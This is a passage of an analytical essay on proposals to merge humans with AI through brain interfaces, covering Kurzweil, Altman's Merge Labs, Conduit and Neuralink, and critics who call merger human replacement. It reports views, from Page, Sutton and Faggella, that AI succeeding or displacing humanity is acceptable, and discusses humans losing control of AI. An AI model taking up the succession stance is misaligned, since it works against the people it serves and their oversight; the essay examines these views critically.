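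The argument also has a problem with speed. Kurzweil expects that by the time people connect to the cloud, the nonbiological part of their minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. His numbers require a ratio of roughly that size. If someone connects in 2035 and computing power doubles every 16 months, the nonbiological part grows only about 180-fold by 2045. To reach a million times the brain's capacity by then, it would have to start at more than 5,000 times.

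Such a person would change more on the day they connected than in the rest of their life, which isn't gradual in any ordinary sense. Starting with a narrow connection and widening it over the years would make it easier to believe they were still the same person, but meanwhile they would be far behind any AI that didn't have to wait.

### Subsense

On September 2, 2026, Subsense, a brain-interface startup in Palo Alto, announced that Kurzweil was joining as its product and vision advisor. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, the company hopes to build a system in which a user inhales charged nanoparticles through the nose, like an allergy spray, and the particles travel into the brain. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles to stimulate neurons in chosen areas or to read their activity.

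At the event, Subsense showed a non-working mock-up of the cap. It was still testing separate parts of the technology and doing some experiments on mice. It hopes to sell medical devices first and a consumer product later.

The company is small. Neurotech Reports' *Subsense Looks to Nanoparticles as Unique BCI Approach* (2025) put its seed funding at $17 million, in a round led by co-founder Artem Sokolov's investment firm. By September 2026 its total funding was $27 million, about a quarter of what Kernel had reportedly raised by 2021.

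Subsense's particles have a clear appeal for Kurzweil, who has predicted for more than twenty years that tiny devices will reach the brain without surgery. However, the particles depend on the cap to control them, so they aren't robots, and nothing the company has shown would connect a cortex to simulated layers. Neuralink took four and a half years from its first public demonstration, when it already had a device in rats, to its first human patient. On the same schedule, Subsense would treat its first patient in early 2031, and it appears to be at an earlier stage than Neuralink was. That would leave less than nine years between a medical trial and the mass adoption Kurzweil expects by the end of the 2030s.

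He didn't present the device as protection against AI. According to Oreskovic, he said the eventual aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, because external devices slow people's access to AI. He added that "the whole point of humans" is to push into new territory and become more than they are.

### Successors who are still us

The idea of merging as a hedge against AI risk describes Kurzweil's position least well, because he would want people to merge with AI even if it carried no risk. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he calls merging "a means to a higher end" and gives the benefits as longer lives and behavior that finally matches people's values.

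In 2005, Kurzweil largely treated merging with AI as the solution to hostile AI, and some of what he says still reflects that view. He told the podcast network TWiT, "It won't be us versus AI." But he now also wants alignment research, regulation and better institutions, which by his own timeline would have to work for years before anyone could connect to AI.

Kurzweil's view is best described as succession. He expects people to become "transcendent beings" who have escaped the limits of their genes. Their intelligence will then, he expects, spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organized to compute as densely as possible. He is plainly delighted by this prospect. He would deny that humanity gives way to anything, because he believes, based on his argument about patterns, that the transcendent beings will be the same people who are alive today. If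 that argument is wrong, the future he welcomes is one in which humanity has been replaced.

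## 2025 and 2026: AI company leaders invest in brain interfaces

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that "the merge happens slowly". He thought discoveries might come so fast by 2035 that the world would go from a breakthrough in materials science one year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next. He expected that many people would live much as they do now, but that some would probably decide to "plug in".

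Merging was much more important in his 2017 essay, where it was the way to stop humans and AI from fighting over which species would dominate. In 2025 his "best path forward" had two steps: solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. Neither step includes merging, and he treats it as a choice that some people will make once AI is already safe.

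Altman's treatment of social media changed in the same way. In 2017 he argued that the merge had begun, citing feeds that determine how people feel. In 2025 he gave the same feeds as his example of misaligned AI, because they exploit "something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". If he was right both times, people first merged with a misaligned AI, which is a good reason to put alignment first, as he now did.

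The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Altman's essay within days in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, and asked about the merge, "Why do people think this is a thing?" Like niplav, he pointed to chess, where human–computer teams beat computers alone only for a while. He added that people still play chess because they want to see two humans compete, and a player connected to a computer would spoil that. On this view, a merged person does worse than AI alone when only the result matters, and may be disqualified from work that people value because a human does it. Altman's essay gives this view some support, since he wrote that people will keep an advantage over AI because humans care about other humans and "don't care very much about machines".

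The argument is strongest against people who want to merge to stay employable, and weaker against those who want to direct AI rather than compete with it. In his 2024 essay, Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, imagined each human as the chief executive of a vast organization of AI workers, limited mainly by the quality of their own goals. He thought a closer link might also let humans make a real contribution by giving AI access to their tacit knowledge, the know-how they can't put into words. He feared that humans "may well lose our primacy" if they didn't try to merge, though he had no idea whether trying would be enough. His comparison suggests one reason for doubt, which is that chief executives are usually short of time to think, and a faster way to issue instructions wouldn't give them more.

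### How Merge Labs came about

In January 2026, the journalist Ashlee Vance wrote in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that Altman had been telling him for at least three years about a secret search for an external brain interface. Altman was therefore discussing the idea privately by about the start of 2023, when he was mostly silent about merging in public and OpenAI was publishing plans for superintelligence that left it out.

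The company grew out of conversations between Altman and Alex Blania, who runs World, an identity verification project whose major backer is Altman. Blania had been thinking about the arrival of AGI, possibly very soon, and became "obsessed" with a device that would help people use it. He, Altman and their colleague Sandro Herbig interviewed scientists across the field and decided that no existing approach would achieve what they wanted. Around September 2024, Vance himself introduced Altman to Sumner Norman, a neuroscientist at the nonprofit Forest Neurotech, which was building brain interfaces that use ultrasound.

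The Financial Times first reported on Merge Labs on August 12, 2025. According to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*, the company had already reached a valuation of $850 million. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives a more cautious account of the same report, in which sources said that the company was aiming for that valuation and that Altman would be a co-founder but wouldn't invest.

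At a dinner with reporters that month, Altman confirmed that OpenAI hoped to back the company: "We have not done that deal yet; I would like us to" (*Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5*). eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes him as saying he "would definitely not sew something" to his brain, but would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond. "Maybe I want read-only," he added. In October, *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) relayed a report that Altman had recruited Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech engineer known for using ultrasound to image and control cells.

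Merge Labs launched on January 15, 2026, with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others. Its six co-founders are Altman, Blania, Herbig, Shapiro, Norman and Tyson Aflalo, who had co-founded Forest Neurotech with Norman. At a valuation of $850 million, the investors would get about 30 percent of the company for that sum if the valuation includes the new money, and about 23 percent if it doesn't.

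This was more than twice what Kernel had reportedly raised in its first five years. Johnson's warnings about human irrelevance had won over few investors, whereas Merge Labs had a famous co-founder and several leading scientists. Its pitch was also simpler, because by 2026 more than a billion people were using chatbots and an investor could easily imagine wanting a quicker way to talk to one.

### OpenAI's money and Altman's interest

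OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup co-founded by OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman's brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* reported that OpenAI made the largest investment in the round, though The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* notes that the exact amount is unknown. Built In's *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* called the investment "circular". OpenAI is funding research that it will also help with, and a successful device would give people another reason to use OpenAI's models.

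OpenAI's announcement lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". That clarifies his role but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Founders usually get shares without paying for them, so Altman could gain from a high valuation even if he invested no money. The deal also has an innocent explanation. An AI company has obvious business reasons to want a better interface, and Bain Capital and the other investors presumably did not want to overpay as a favor to Altman.

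Altman's outside investments were already a sensitive subject. Some of the directors who fired him in November 2023 had been uneasy about how little they knew of his startup holdings, according to Business Today (2026), and the next board tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. On May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for those rules and for a briefing on the audit committee that applies them. James Comer, the House committee's chairman, wrote that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details. His main example of a possible conflict was Helion, a fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million. Altman had reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a price that would have raised the company's value more than sixfold.

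Comer's letter doesn't mention Merge Labs, but its document request would cover any rules OpenAI applied to that deal. The investment went ahead. Altman had no brain-interface company to promote in 2017, which is also relevant when weighing his views on merging.

### Molecules, ultrasound and AI

Each electrode detects only the neurons close to it, so reaching more of the brain takes more electrodes, and reaching deeper does more damage. Even the deepest current devices penetrate only a few millimeters. Merge Labs wants to cover most of the brain without putting hardware into the tissue. On its hiring page, the company describes interfaces that connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes".

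As far as the founders have explained it, reading from the brain would work like this:

- Neurons acquire a special protein, which acts as a "molecular reporter". Its response to sound changes with what the cell is doing.
- A device sends ultrasound into the brain and records the echoes. Ultrasound can travel many centimeters through tissue, and Norman says it can still distinguish details a hundred microns across, about the width of a hair.
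- AI software interprets the echoes and estimates what the person is trying to do.

Like Kernel's Flow helmet, ordinary ultrasound detects neural activity only through changes in blood flow, which lag the activity by seconds. A reporter protein inside the neuron could in principle reveal activity sooner and more precisely. Shapiro's laboratory has built such reporters from protein shells made by certain floating microbes, whose gas filling scatters sound strongly. But a cube of cortex a hundred microns on each side contains a few dozen neurons, so the device might blend their signals unless only some of them contained reporters.

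AI has to make up for what the hardware misses. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI anticipates "AI operating systems" that can interpret intent, adapt to each user and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals". OpenAI will also help build scientific models to speed up the biological research.

Merge Labs also wants to send signals into the brain. One candidate method is sonogenetics, which gives neurons a protein that responds to the push of a sound wave, so that a pulse of ultrasound can make them fire. Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* notes that the protein can end up in the wrong cells and that its reaction speed limits how precisely the firing can be timed.

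This goes well beyond the read-only device that Altman said he might want, and it would lose that device's protection against manipulation. Merge Labs would then need an AI that people could trust to act on their neurons.

### How much of the plan works

Researchers have tested parts of this plan on animals and people, but nobody has combined them. In 2021 Norman and his colleagues used ultrasound images of blood flow to predict which way a monkey was about to move its eyes or hand. In 2024 a team that included Norman and Shapiro imaged the brain of a man who had a clear plastic window in his skull after an injury. From the images, they could tell when he was playing a simple video game or strumming a guitar. Both experiments required an opening in the skull, because bone absorbs and distorts ultrasound.

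Another startup, Aleph, has since made progress without opening the skull. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents what the company believes is the most detailed image of the blood vessels in a living human brain. Nobody has decoded a thought from this image. Aleph hopes to record from a million separate points throughout the brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each point would average the activity of about 86,000 of them.

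The molecular part is further behind. Scientists have used sound-reflecting proteins in cells and in mice, but Merge Labs hasn't shown that they can be used to detect thoughts in a person, or explained how they would get into the brain. Vance presumes that a gene therapy would deliver the instructions for making them. He reports that no current therapy could spread widely enough, and that a dose for an adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A mistake might also be hard to undo, because an altered gene is much harder to remove than an implant.

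Built In Vancouver's *Merge Labs* lists 32 employees and openings for a "Neuron Whisperer", who will grow neurons in the laboratory, and for a scientist who will study whether the immune system reacts to the proteins. Blania told Vance that the work would "probably take many years". Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, a summary of a report in Nature, estimates that it will take decades.

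The first version may also be less gentle than "noninvasive" suggests. According to Core Memory, it might sit on the dura, the membrane between the skull and the brain. Surgeons would have to open the skull to put it there, but wouldn't have to sew anything into the brain itself.

Other companies are relying on similar physics. Constantin (2026) reported in *'The pieces are finally in place'* that Bridge Neurotech had raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery. Oreskovic reported that Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, is also trying to avoid surgery.

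### From survival to convenience

Technology leaders now give much less frightening reasons for building these devices. In 2016 and 2017, Musk and Altman argued that people needed to merge with AI to avoid becoming like house cats to it or losing a conflict between species. Merge Labs says its mission is "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI says brain interfaces will give people "a natural, human-centered way" to use AI.

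Neither Merge Labs, in its mission statement, nor OpenAI, in its announcement, claims that merging will make AI safer. OpenAI uses the word "safe" only for devices that won't harm their users. Blania came closest to the old urgency when he told Core Memory that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself". He reasoned that it would make AI "meaningful to us" and widen people's experience of the world. He seems to worry that people will have little part in what AI achieves. Musk had a similar thought in 2019, when he spoke of an option to go along for the ride.

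Merge Labs' aims therefore don't amount to merger as a solution, a hedge or a succession. They are easier to defend because the main objections from 2017 to 2021 were to the claim about safety. A device that only has to help people imagine, create and communicate doesn't need to change an AI's goals. The slowness of human thought isn't a problem either, because someone can enjoy a richer experience without processing information faster than a data center.

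Merge Labs and OpenAI may also have softened their tone to suit regulators and customers, although nobody involved has confirmed this. But the old argument hasn't entirely gone away. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes a widespread expectation in Silicon Valley that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Merge Labs' name also comes from the idea behind Altman's essay.

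Norman told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so technology that restores lost functions will eventually create new ones. Bostrom had argued nearly the opposite, that enhancing a healthy brain is much harder than repairing a damaged one. Norman has a point about devices that read intentions, since the same hardware could serve paralyzed and healthy people. But it would restore a paralyzed person's ability to communicate, while giving a healthy person an alternative to a keyboard and a voice that already work.

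### Sutskever, Wang and Musk

Ilya Sutskever made the most serious argument for merging in this period, although he disliked the idea. He co-founded OpenAI, co-led its Superalignment team and now runs Safe Superintelligence. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he considered a world that has already gone fairly well, in which everyone has a loyal AI that earns money for them, advocates for them in politics and sends them a short report. The owner reads the report and tells the AI to keep going. Sutskever thought this was precarious because the owner no longer takes part in anything.

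He answered that people could become part AI, using a much more advanced version of Neuralink. "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution," he said. The person would then understand whatever the AI understood, and so would be fully involved in any situation the AI was in.

Musk wanted a fast connection between brains and AI to keep the AI on people's side. Sutskever assumed the AI was already on their side and treated merger as a way to keep people from gradually losing control of it. His argument therefore avoids the objection that merging can't align an AI.

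A brain interface that transmitted all of an AI's reasoning would run into Bostrom's objection, because the brain would still have to make sense of it. Summaries would be easier to absorb, but they would not resolve Sutskever's original worry about an owner who only reads summaries.

In June 2025, around the time he left Scale AI to lead Meta's superintelligence effort, Alexandr Wang told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that he wanted to wait to have children until brain interfaces worked. He explained that young brains are especially adaptable, so children who grew up with such a device would learn to use it in ways that adults couldn't. The idea has some basis, since brains adapt to cochlear implants better when children get them early. But those implants give deaf children hearing, while parents of a healthy child would have to accept brain surgery for a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated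 in a healthy adult.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that Neuralink might one day take an approximate snapshot of a person's mind, which could then be put into one of Tesla's humanoid robots. He guessed that this was less than twenty years away and conceded that the copy would differ a little from the original. Such a copy might appeal to someone who is afraid of dying, but it would do little to protect anyone from a hostile AI. The idea is also somewhat closer to succession than Musk's position in 2018.

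He hasn't given up on merging living people with machines. Vance's cover story for LIFE, also called *The Merge*, presents him as believing that Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, is a sign of a future in which humans and machines become one. Vance writes that while other people use chat windows, Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". That is an exaggeration, since Arbaugh would still talk to any AI through a screen.

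Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman and Musk were both discussing the singularity in public. Altman said it was the first time in more than a decade that he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence. The remark is a little surprising, since he had written *The Merge* and co-founded a brain-interface company in 2025.

### From OpenAI to Conduit

Naomi Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI on July 23, 2026, and started the next day at Conduit, a startup trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicted that within a couple of years people would mainly talk to AI by thinking. She describes in detail what this would be like, in scenes she considers "optimistic but highly plausible".

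In the 2027 scene, she puts on a headband and looks over a coding agent's work. She is confused by the labels on a plot, annoyed by a paragraph and curious about some equations. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model turns these vague reactions into a clear written request and sends it to the agent. By 2030 AI companies have trained their models to accept the encoded thoughts directly, so she can send mental images. By 2035 the device also writes to her brain, and the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb".

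With the 2027 device, she makes three requests totaling 48 words in 30 seconds. That is 96 words a minute, about two-thirds the speed of ordinary speech. The device is attractive because she doesn't have to stop reading or work out how to phrase anything. This is a better case for a brain interface than Musk's complaint about bandwidth, because it doesn't require people to think faster than they do now.

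This convenience also has a drawback, because the model works out what she meant partly from "the kinds of things I might say". In one scene, she is making coffee and briefly thinks about a job candidate she is meeting for lunch the next day. The agent infers, without being asked, that she would want an updated chart. She is pleased, but it is hard to tell how much of the decision was hers. When a model completes a half-formed thought and the result sounds sensible, the user may well accept it as what they had been thinking. A headband could influence people in this way even if it only reads the brain.

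Conduit records people's brain activity while they write and trains a model to predict the text, using far more data than any university has collected. Bashkansky reports that the model's guesses are getting closer in meaning to what people wrote, and that accuracy rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in hours of data. She compares the current stage to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that wrote fluent but unreliable text. Language models improved enormously after that, but their developers could train them on text that people had already written, whereas Conduit has to record all its data itself.

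The arguments of 2017 still matter at Conduit. Bashkansky quotes Altman's two-species passage and Musk's claim that a merged AI "wouldn't be 'other'". He also says that Urban's essay on Neuralink, which presented Musk's case for merging as protection against AI, inspired one of Conduit's co-founders to enter the field.

She joined for the vision, the people and the "fun problems", though she also calls the result a "human-in-the-loop vision of the future", in which AI empowers people instead of replacing them. But she writes that how superhuman 2035 looks depends on how superhuman society decides to make its AIs, and that perhaps people will choose to pace themselves. If she is right, a headband can keep people involved only if something else restrains AI, whereas Musk had recommended merging because he thought nothing would restrain it.

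### Patients and speeds in late 2026

Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). They use it to control computers, phones and robotic limbs. On November 25 the company announced that the FDA had approved LINK, its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Neuralink had more than 30 participants by then. Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis. Silverman pointed out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run a trial isn't approval of the implant. Neuralink hadn't announced how many people would take part or when the study would end.

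Implants that restore speech have produced some of the best results. A person who can no longer speak tries to say a word, and software identifies it from activity in the parts of the brain that control the mouth and throat. In 2023 two research teams in California reached 62 and 78 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong.

Accuracy has since improved greatly. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who used his implant every day for two years without researchers present and was able to work full time. He used it for about 3,800 hours, or more than five hours a day. In September, Paradromics announced that its first participant had chatted with her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

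These devices have changed their users' lives, but they don't yet give anyone a faster connection than a healthy person already has. The faster of the 2023 systems reached 78 words a minute, about 2.6 times the earlier estimate for thumb typing and half the speed of speech. Because such systems work by detecting a person's attempts to speak, there is reason to expect them to level off near the speed of speech.

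Musk's forecasts from 2017 can now be compared with the results.

| Musk's forecast in 2017 | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A medical product on the market in about four years | Neuralink has permission for a pivotal trial and nothing on sale | Wrong, and at least five years late |
| Use by people without disabilities in 8 to 10 years (2025 to 2027) | Neuralink is still testing the device on people with serious disabilities | Almost certainly wrong |
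| "Consensual telepathy" between people with implants (no firm date) | Implants produce text, speech and cursor movements | Hasn't happened |
| AI will beat people at video games far more complex than Go | OpenAI's system beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019 | Right |

The second forecast still has about a year left. To meet it, Neuralink would have to complete a trial it has only just received permission to start, win approval, and persuade regulators and surgeons to operate on healthy people, all by the end of 2027. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has matured and proved consistently safe. Musk did say that his date depended on regulators and on how well the device worked in disabled patients, which explains the delay but could also explain missing almost any date.

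The hardware has improved at a fairly ordinary rate. At the rate of progress that Urban cited in 2017, researchers would record about 1,160 neurons at once in a human brain by 2026. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. The comparison is loose because an electrode can pick up more than one neuron or none at all, but there is no sign of the sudden jump that Musk's timetable required.

His 2024 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would have a Neuralink within a couple of decades looks equally hard to meet. The number of users would have to double about every nine months for 18 years to grow from 30 to 300 million by 2044. It grew by roughly half between January and November 2026.

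Musk forecast AI much more accurately than implants, which is a problem for a plan that needed the two to arrive close together. Since 2017, AI has overtaken people at one difficult task after another, while the most advanced implants are still catching up with human speech.

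## The charge that merger is human replacement in softer words

Some people in AI say openly that machines should take over from humans, and that it would be fine if humans then disappeared. Critics of the merge think Altman and other technology leaders are heading for the same outcome but describe it more gently.

### Page's quarrel with Musk

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the most famous person linked to open succession, but almost all the evidence about his views comes from other people. The main witness is Musk, who testified in Oakland, California, on April 28, 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced the whole story of OpenAI to Page calling him a "specieist", an insult for someone prejudiced in favor of his own species. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk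 said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

The story suited Musk, who wanted the jury to see OpenAI as a public-spirited alternative to Google. Versions of it were in print before he sued in 2024, so he didn't invent it for the trial. Walter Isaacson's biography sets the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Business Insider (2023) relayed a New York Times account that set it at his 2015 party, at a resort in Napa Valley. The two men may have argued more than once.

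The physicist Max Tegmark described Page's reasons in his book *Life 3.0*. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, cites the book for Page's claim that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page reportedly thought restraining digital minds would be wrong. This account is also second-hand, but Tegmark had no legal stake in it.

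Business Insider adds that Page expected humans to merge with machines eventually. By June 2016 Musk was recommending a merger, although he and Page had fallen out over whether humans matter more than AI. Musk wanted a merger so that humans could still compete. Torres reports that Page pictured many kinds of intelligence competing for resources until "the best would win". Predicting a merger therefore doesn't show whether someone thinks humans matter more than AI.

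### Sutton's argument and Faggella's successor

Richard Sutton has made the case for succession in his own words. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four parts:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
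2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. In his view, the universe has gone from dust to stars, to planets and then to life, and humans are now starting a new stage by designing intelligent beings. In *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA, Sutton (2026) urged his audience to embrace this "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

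Even if all four steps are true, they show only that power will move to more intelligent beings, not how fast, on what terms, or whether this will be good. Sutton accepted that some outcomes would be bad. The first step is also weaker than it looks. Countries phased out most ozone-depleting chemicals without a world government, although those chemicals were much easier to give up than AI would be.

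Sutton said people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship wouldn't be much comfort, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand them the future. Sutton replied that humanity's record is far from perfect, which made him open to change. He agreed that people should try to make the future good, and he wanted any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

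That condition is hard to combine with his first step, because if nobody can decide for humanity, nobody can consent for it either. Someone who turns down an implant still can't opt out of living in a world run by AIs. The condition is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's remarks, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that people "should not resist" the succession.

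Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor". Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that this means an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". Faggella expects humanity to "fade out" soon after artificial general intelligence arrives. He doubts that people will have much control over this, but hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

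Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. He told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humans are a torch that carries its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

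This argument requires the successor to be conscious, but Faggella's definition doesn't guarantee that. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from capability, but a machine could perhaps be brilliant at surviving and spreading through the galaxy without feeling anything. In that case, humanity would have given way to a successor that can't carry on what is morally valuable.

Sutton and Faggella both treat merger as one form succession could take. Sutton's conclusion covers "augmented humans" as well as AIs, and the show notes for Faggella's podcast list "man-machine merger" alongside AGI as things that will take life "beyond humanity". Both ideas also came up in a conversation over drinks after the symposium. A biologist was excited about merging and wanted AI to work out how to do it, then direct its own evolution and ours. A researcher from a major AI company said it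 was fine if humans didn't survive at all, because AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on. If people who favor replacement see merger as a route to it, critics have some reason to be suspicious of others who recommend merger.

### The case against Altman

Two essays from 2026 make the charge in full, one in Truthdig and the other by the philosopher Émile Torres in The Nation on July 7. They use many of the same quotations, so they are largely a single case rather than two independent ones.

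Writing in Truthdig, Torres starts from Altman's claim that humans and superintelligent AI will come into conflict unless they form one team. Torres argues that humans would have to become digital, since a superintelligence can't become a biological human. Digital people would have no bodies and wouldn't age, and according to Torres they could share memories so easily that the boundaries between them would blur. They would be a new species, and once everyone had joined it or died, *Homo sapiens* would be gone. Torres concludes that under Altman's proposal, the only way for humanity to avoid extinction "is to go extinct", and calls him a "pro-extinctionist".

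Critics who make this charge rely mostly on what Altman said in 2016 and 2017. They cite his line in *The Merge* that humans will "design our own descendants" and the choice he poses there between merging and fading away. They also cite his talk of enslavement and uploading in his New Yorker interview. In that interview he also said that people need to "level up" because their descendants will either conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness forever. In 2026 he told the magazine that winning, to him, means that "people crazy uplevel" and a science-fiction future comes true "for all of us".

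These quotations show that Altman expected enormous changes to human beings and looked forward to some of them. In 2017 he did not describe a future in which people stay as they are and live well alongside superintelligence. Anyone who wants that future has good reason to find the essay alarming.

Altman's statements don't show that he wants humanity replaced. "Descendants" could mean AIs or uploaded minds, but it could also mean children whose parents chose their genes. His essay predicts genetic enhancement in the same sentence as superhuman AI and doesn't mention uploading. Truthdig sets aside Altman's own examples of the merge, electrodes and friendship with a chatbot, and writes that what he "is really getting at" is far more radical. The uploading comes from the 2016 interview, where he called it the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, which implies that there are less crazy versions.

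The critics' account of what will happen to people who refuse is even less accurate. Torres writes that by Altman's own account they will be "enslaved and then eliminated", and that this is his best-case scenario. Altman was describing a future without any merge, in which he thought either humans or AI might enslave the other. His best case was the merge itself, with a team whose members care about one another. His 2017 essay didn't discuss what would happen to people who stayed outside the merge, which is a serious omission but isn't a plan to enslave them. By 2025 he expected many people to go on living much as they do now.

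Torres has the same problem with definitions as Altman did. Torres cites students who have chatbots write their essays and lonely people who befriend AI companions as evidence that the merge has begun, but describes minds uploaded to computers to show that it means extinction. The students' dependence on AI is worrying, but they are still human, and it would take a separate argument to show that such dependence leads to uploading. Torres offers part of one, suggesting that people get used to each small step until they stop resisting. That seems plausible for chatbots, though people might still refuse to give up their bodies.

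### How many people believe it

The critics probably exaggerate how common the belief is. Torres writes that nearly everyone in the field, including people who fear AI, agrees that the age of biological humans is ending. The Wall Street Journal essay calls acceptance of replacement "a niche position in the AI world", though one with influential believers. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told Faggella's symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool, Faggella said this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree.

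Vox says this isn't a fringe view and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but attending doesn't mean agreeing with the organizer. As an example of technology leaders coming on board, Vox also cites a post by Altman to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI development. The post, "you cannot outaccelerate me", sounds more like a joke between rivals than an opinion about human extinction.

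Torres has faced a similar criticism before. With the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the term "TESCREAL" for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. Grouping people by shared vocabulary risks putting Page and Musk in the same group.

### Why the idea might spread anyway

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) tries to explain why people come to believe that AI should replace humanity, whether or not they are right. He starts with the discomfort of AI developers. Most know the argument that AI could end in disaster but are speeding up its development anyway, and almost everybody wants to be the hero of their own story. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad. An idea that makes replacement seem good, heroic or at least inevitable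 relieves this discomfort, so Kulveit expects it to spread.

He thinks such an idea will borrow from older ones. Some of these disparage humans, for example by calling them dumb apes. Others describe AIs as our children, as Moravec did, or treat an AI victory as the direction of history.

Kulveit's essay isn't about implants, and it mentions human–AI "symbiosis" mainly as something that certain chatbot personas promote, but his explanation could also apply to merger. Developers who believe that people will merge with AI can see themselves as heroes and expect progress to continue without anyone being replaced. This belief relieves the tension and is easier to accept than open succession, which would require people to welcome their own disappearance. That might help explain why merger has had more famous supporters, but nobody has tested the idea.

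Explaining why people like an idea also doesn't show that the idea is false. A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* warned that such explanations can easily turn into attacks on the people who hold the belief, and pointed out that someone could explain the fear of AI in the same way, by the thrill of having a secret, high-stakes insight. Kulveit replied that he doubted careful reasoning did much to spread these forms of successionism, since almost no philosophers endorse them.

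He says successionists often retreat to a modest claim, that some form of succession may one day be desirable, when their real claim is that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Supporters of merger can retreat in the same way. They can easily defend the idea that some people might one day choose to combine with AI and be glad they did, but most of the leaders were predicting something like the merger that might come out of a race between companies, which is much harder to defend.

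### Four questions

Whether merger amounts to replacement depends on how free people are to refuse it, what happens to those who do, how much of a person is left afterward, and who decides. The leaders gave different answers, and some changed their minds.

| Leader | Do unmerged humans continue? | Is refusing a real option? | What of the person survives? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Yes, perhaps as something like pets | Yes, at the price of being left behind | The brain, with AI as an added layer; later, also approximate copies in robots | Billions of merged people, collectively |
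| Altman | 2017: no future described except fading away. 2025: many live much as they do now | 2017: not discussed. 2025: yes | Anything from the whole person (a chatbot friend) to software alone | 2017: the world, through coordination he didn't describe. 2025: no single person, company or country |
| Johnson | He couldn't imagine them being relevant in 2050 | Only by accepting irrelevance, and perhaps extinction | Possibly nothing that people today would recognize | People keep "authorial power"; he didn't say how |
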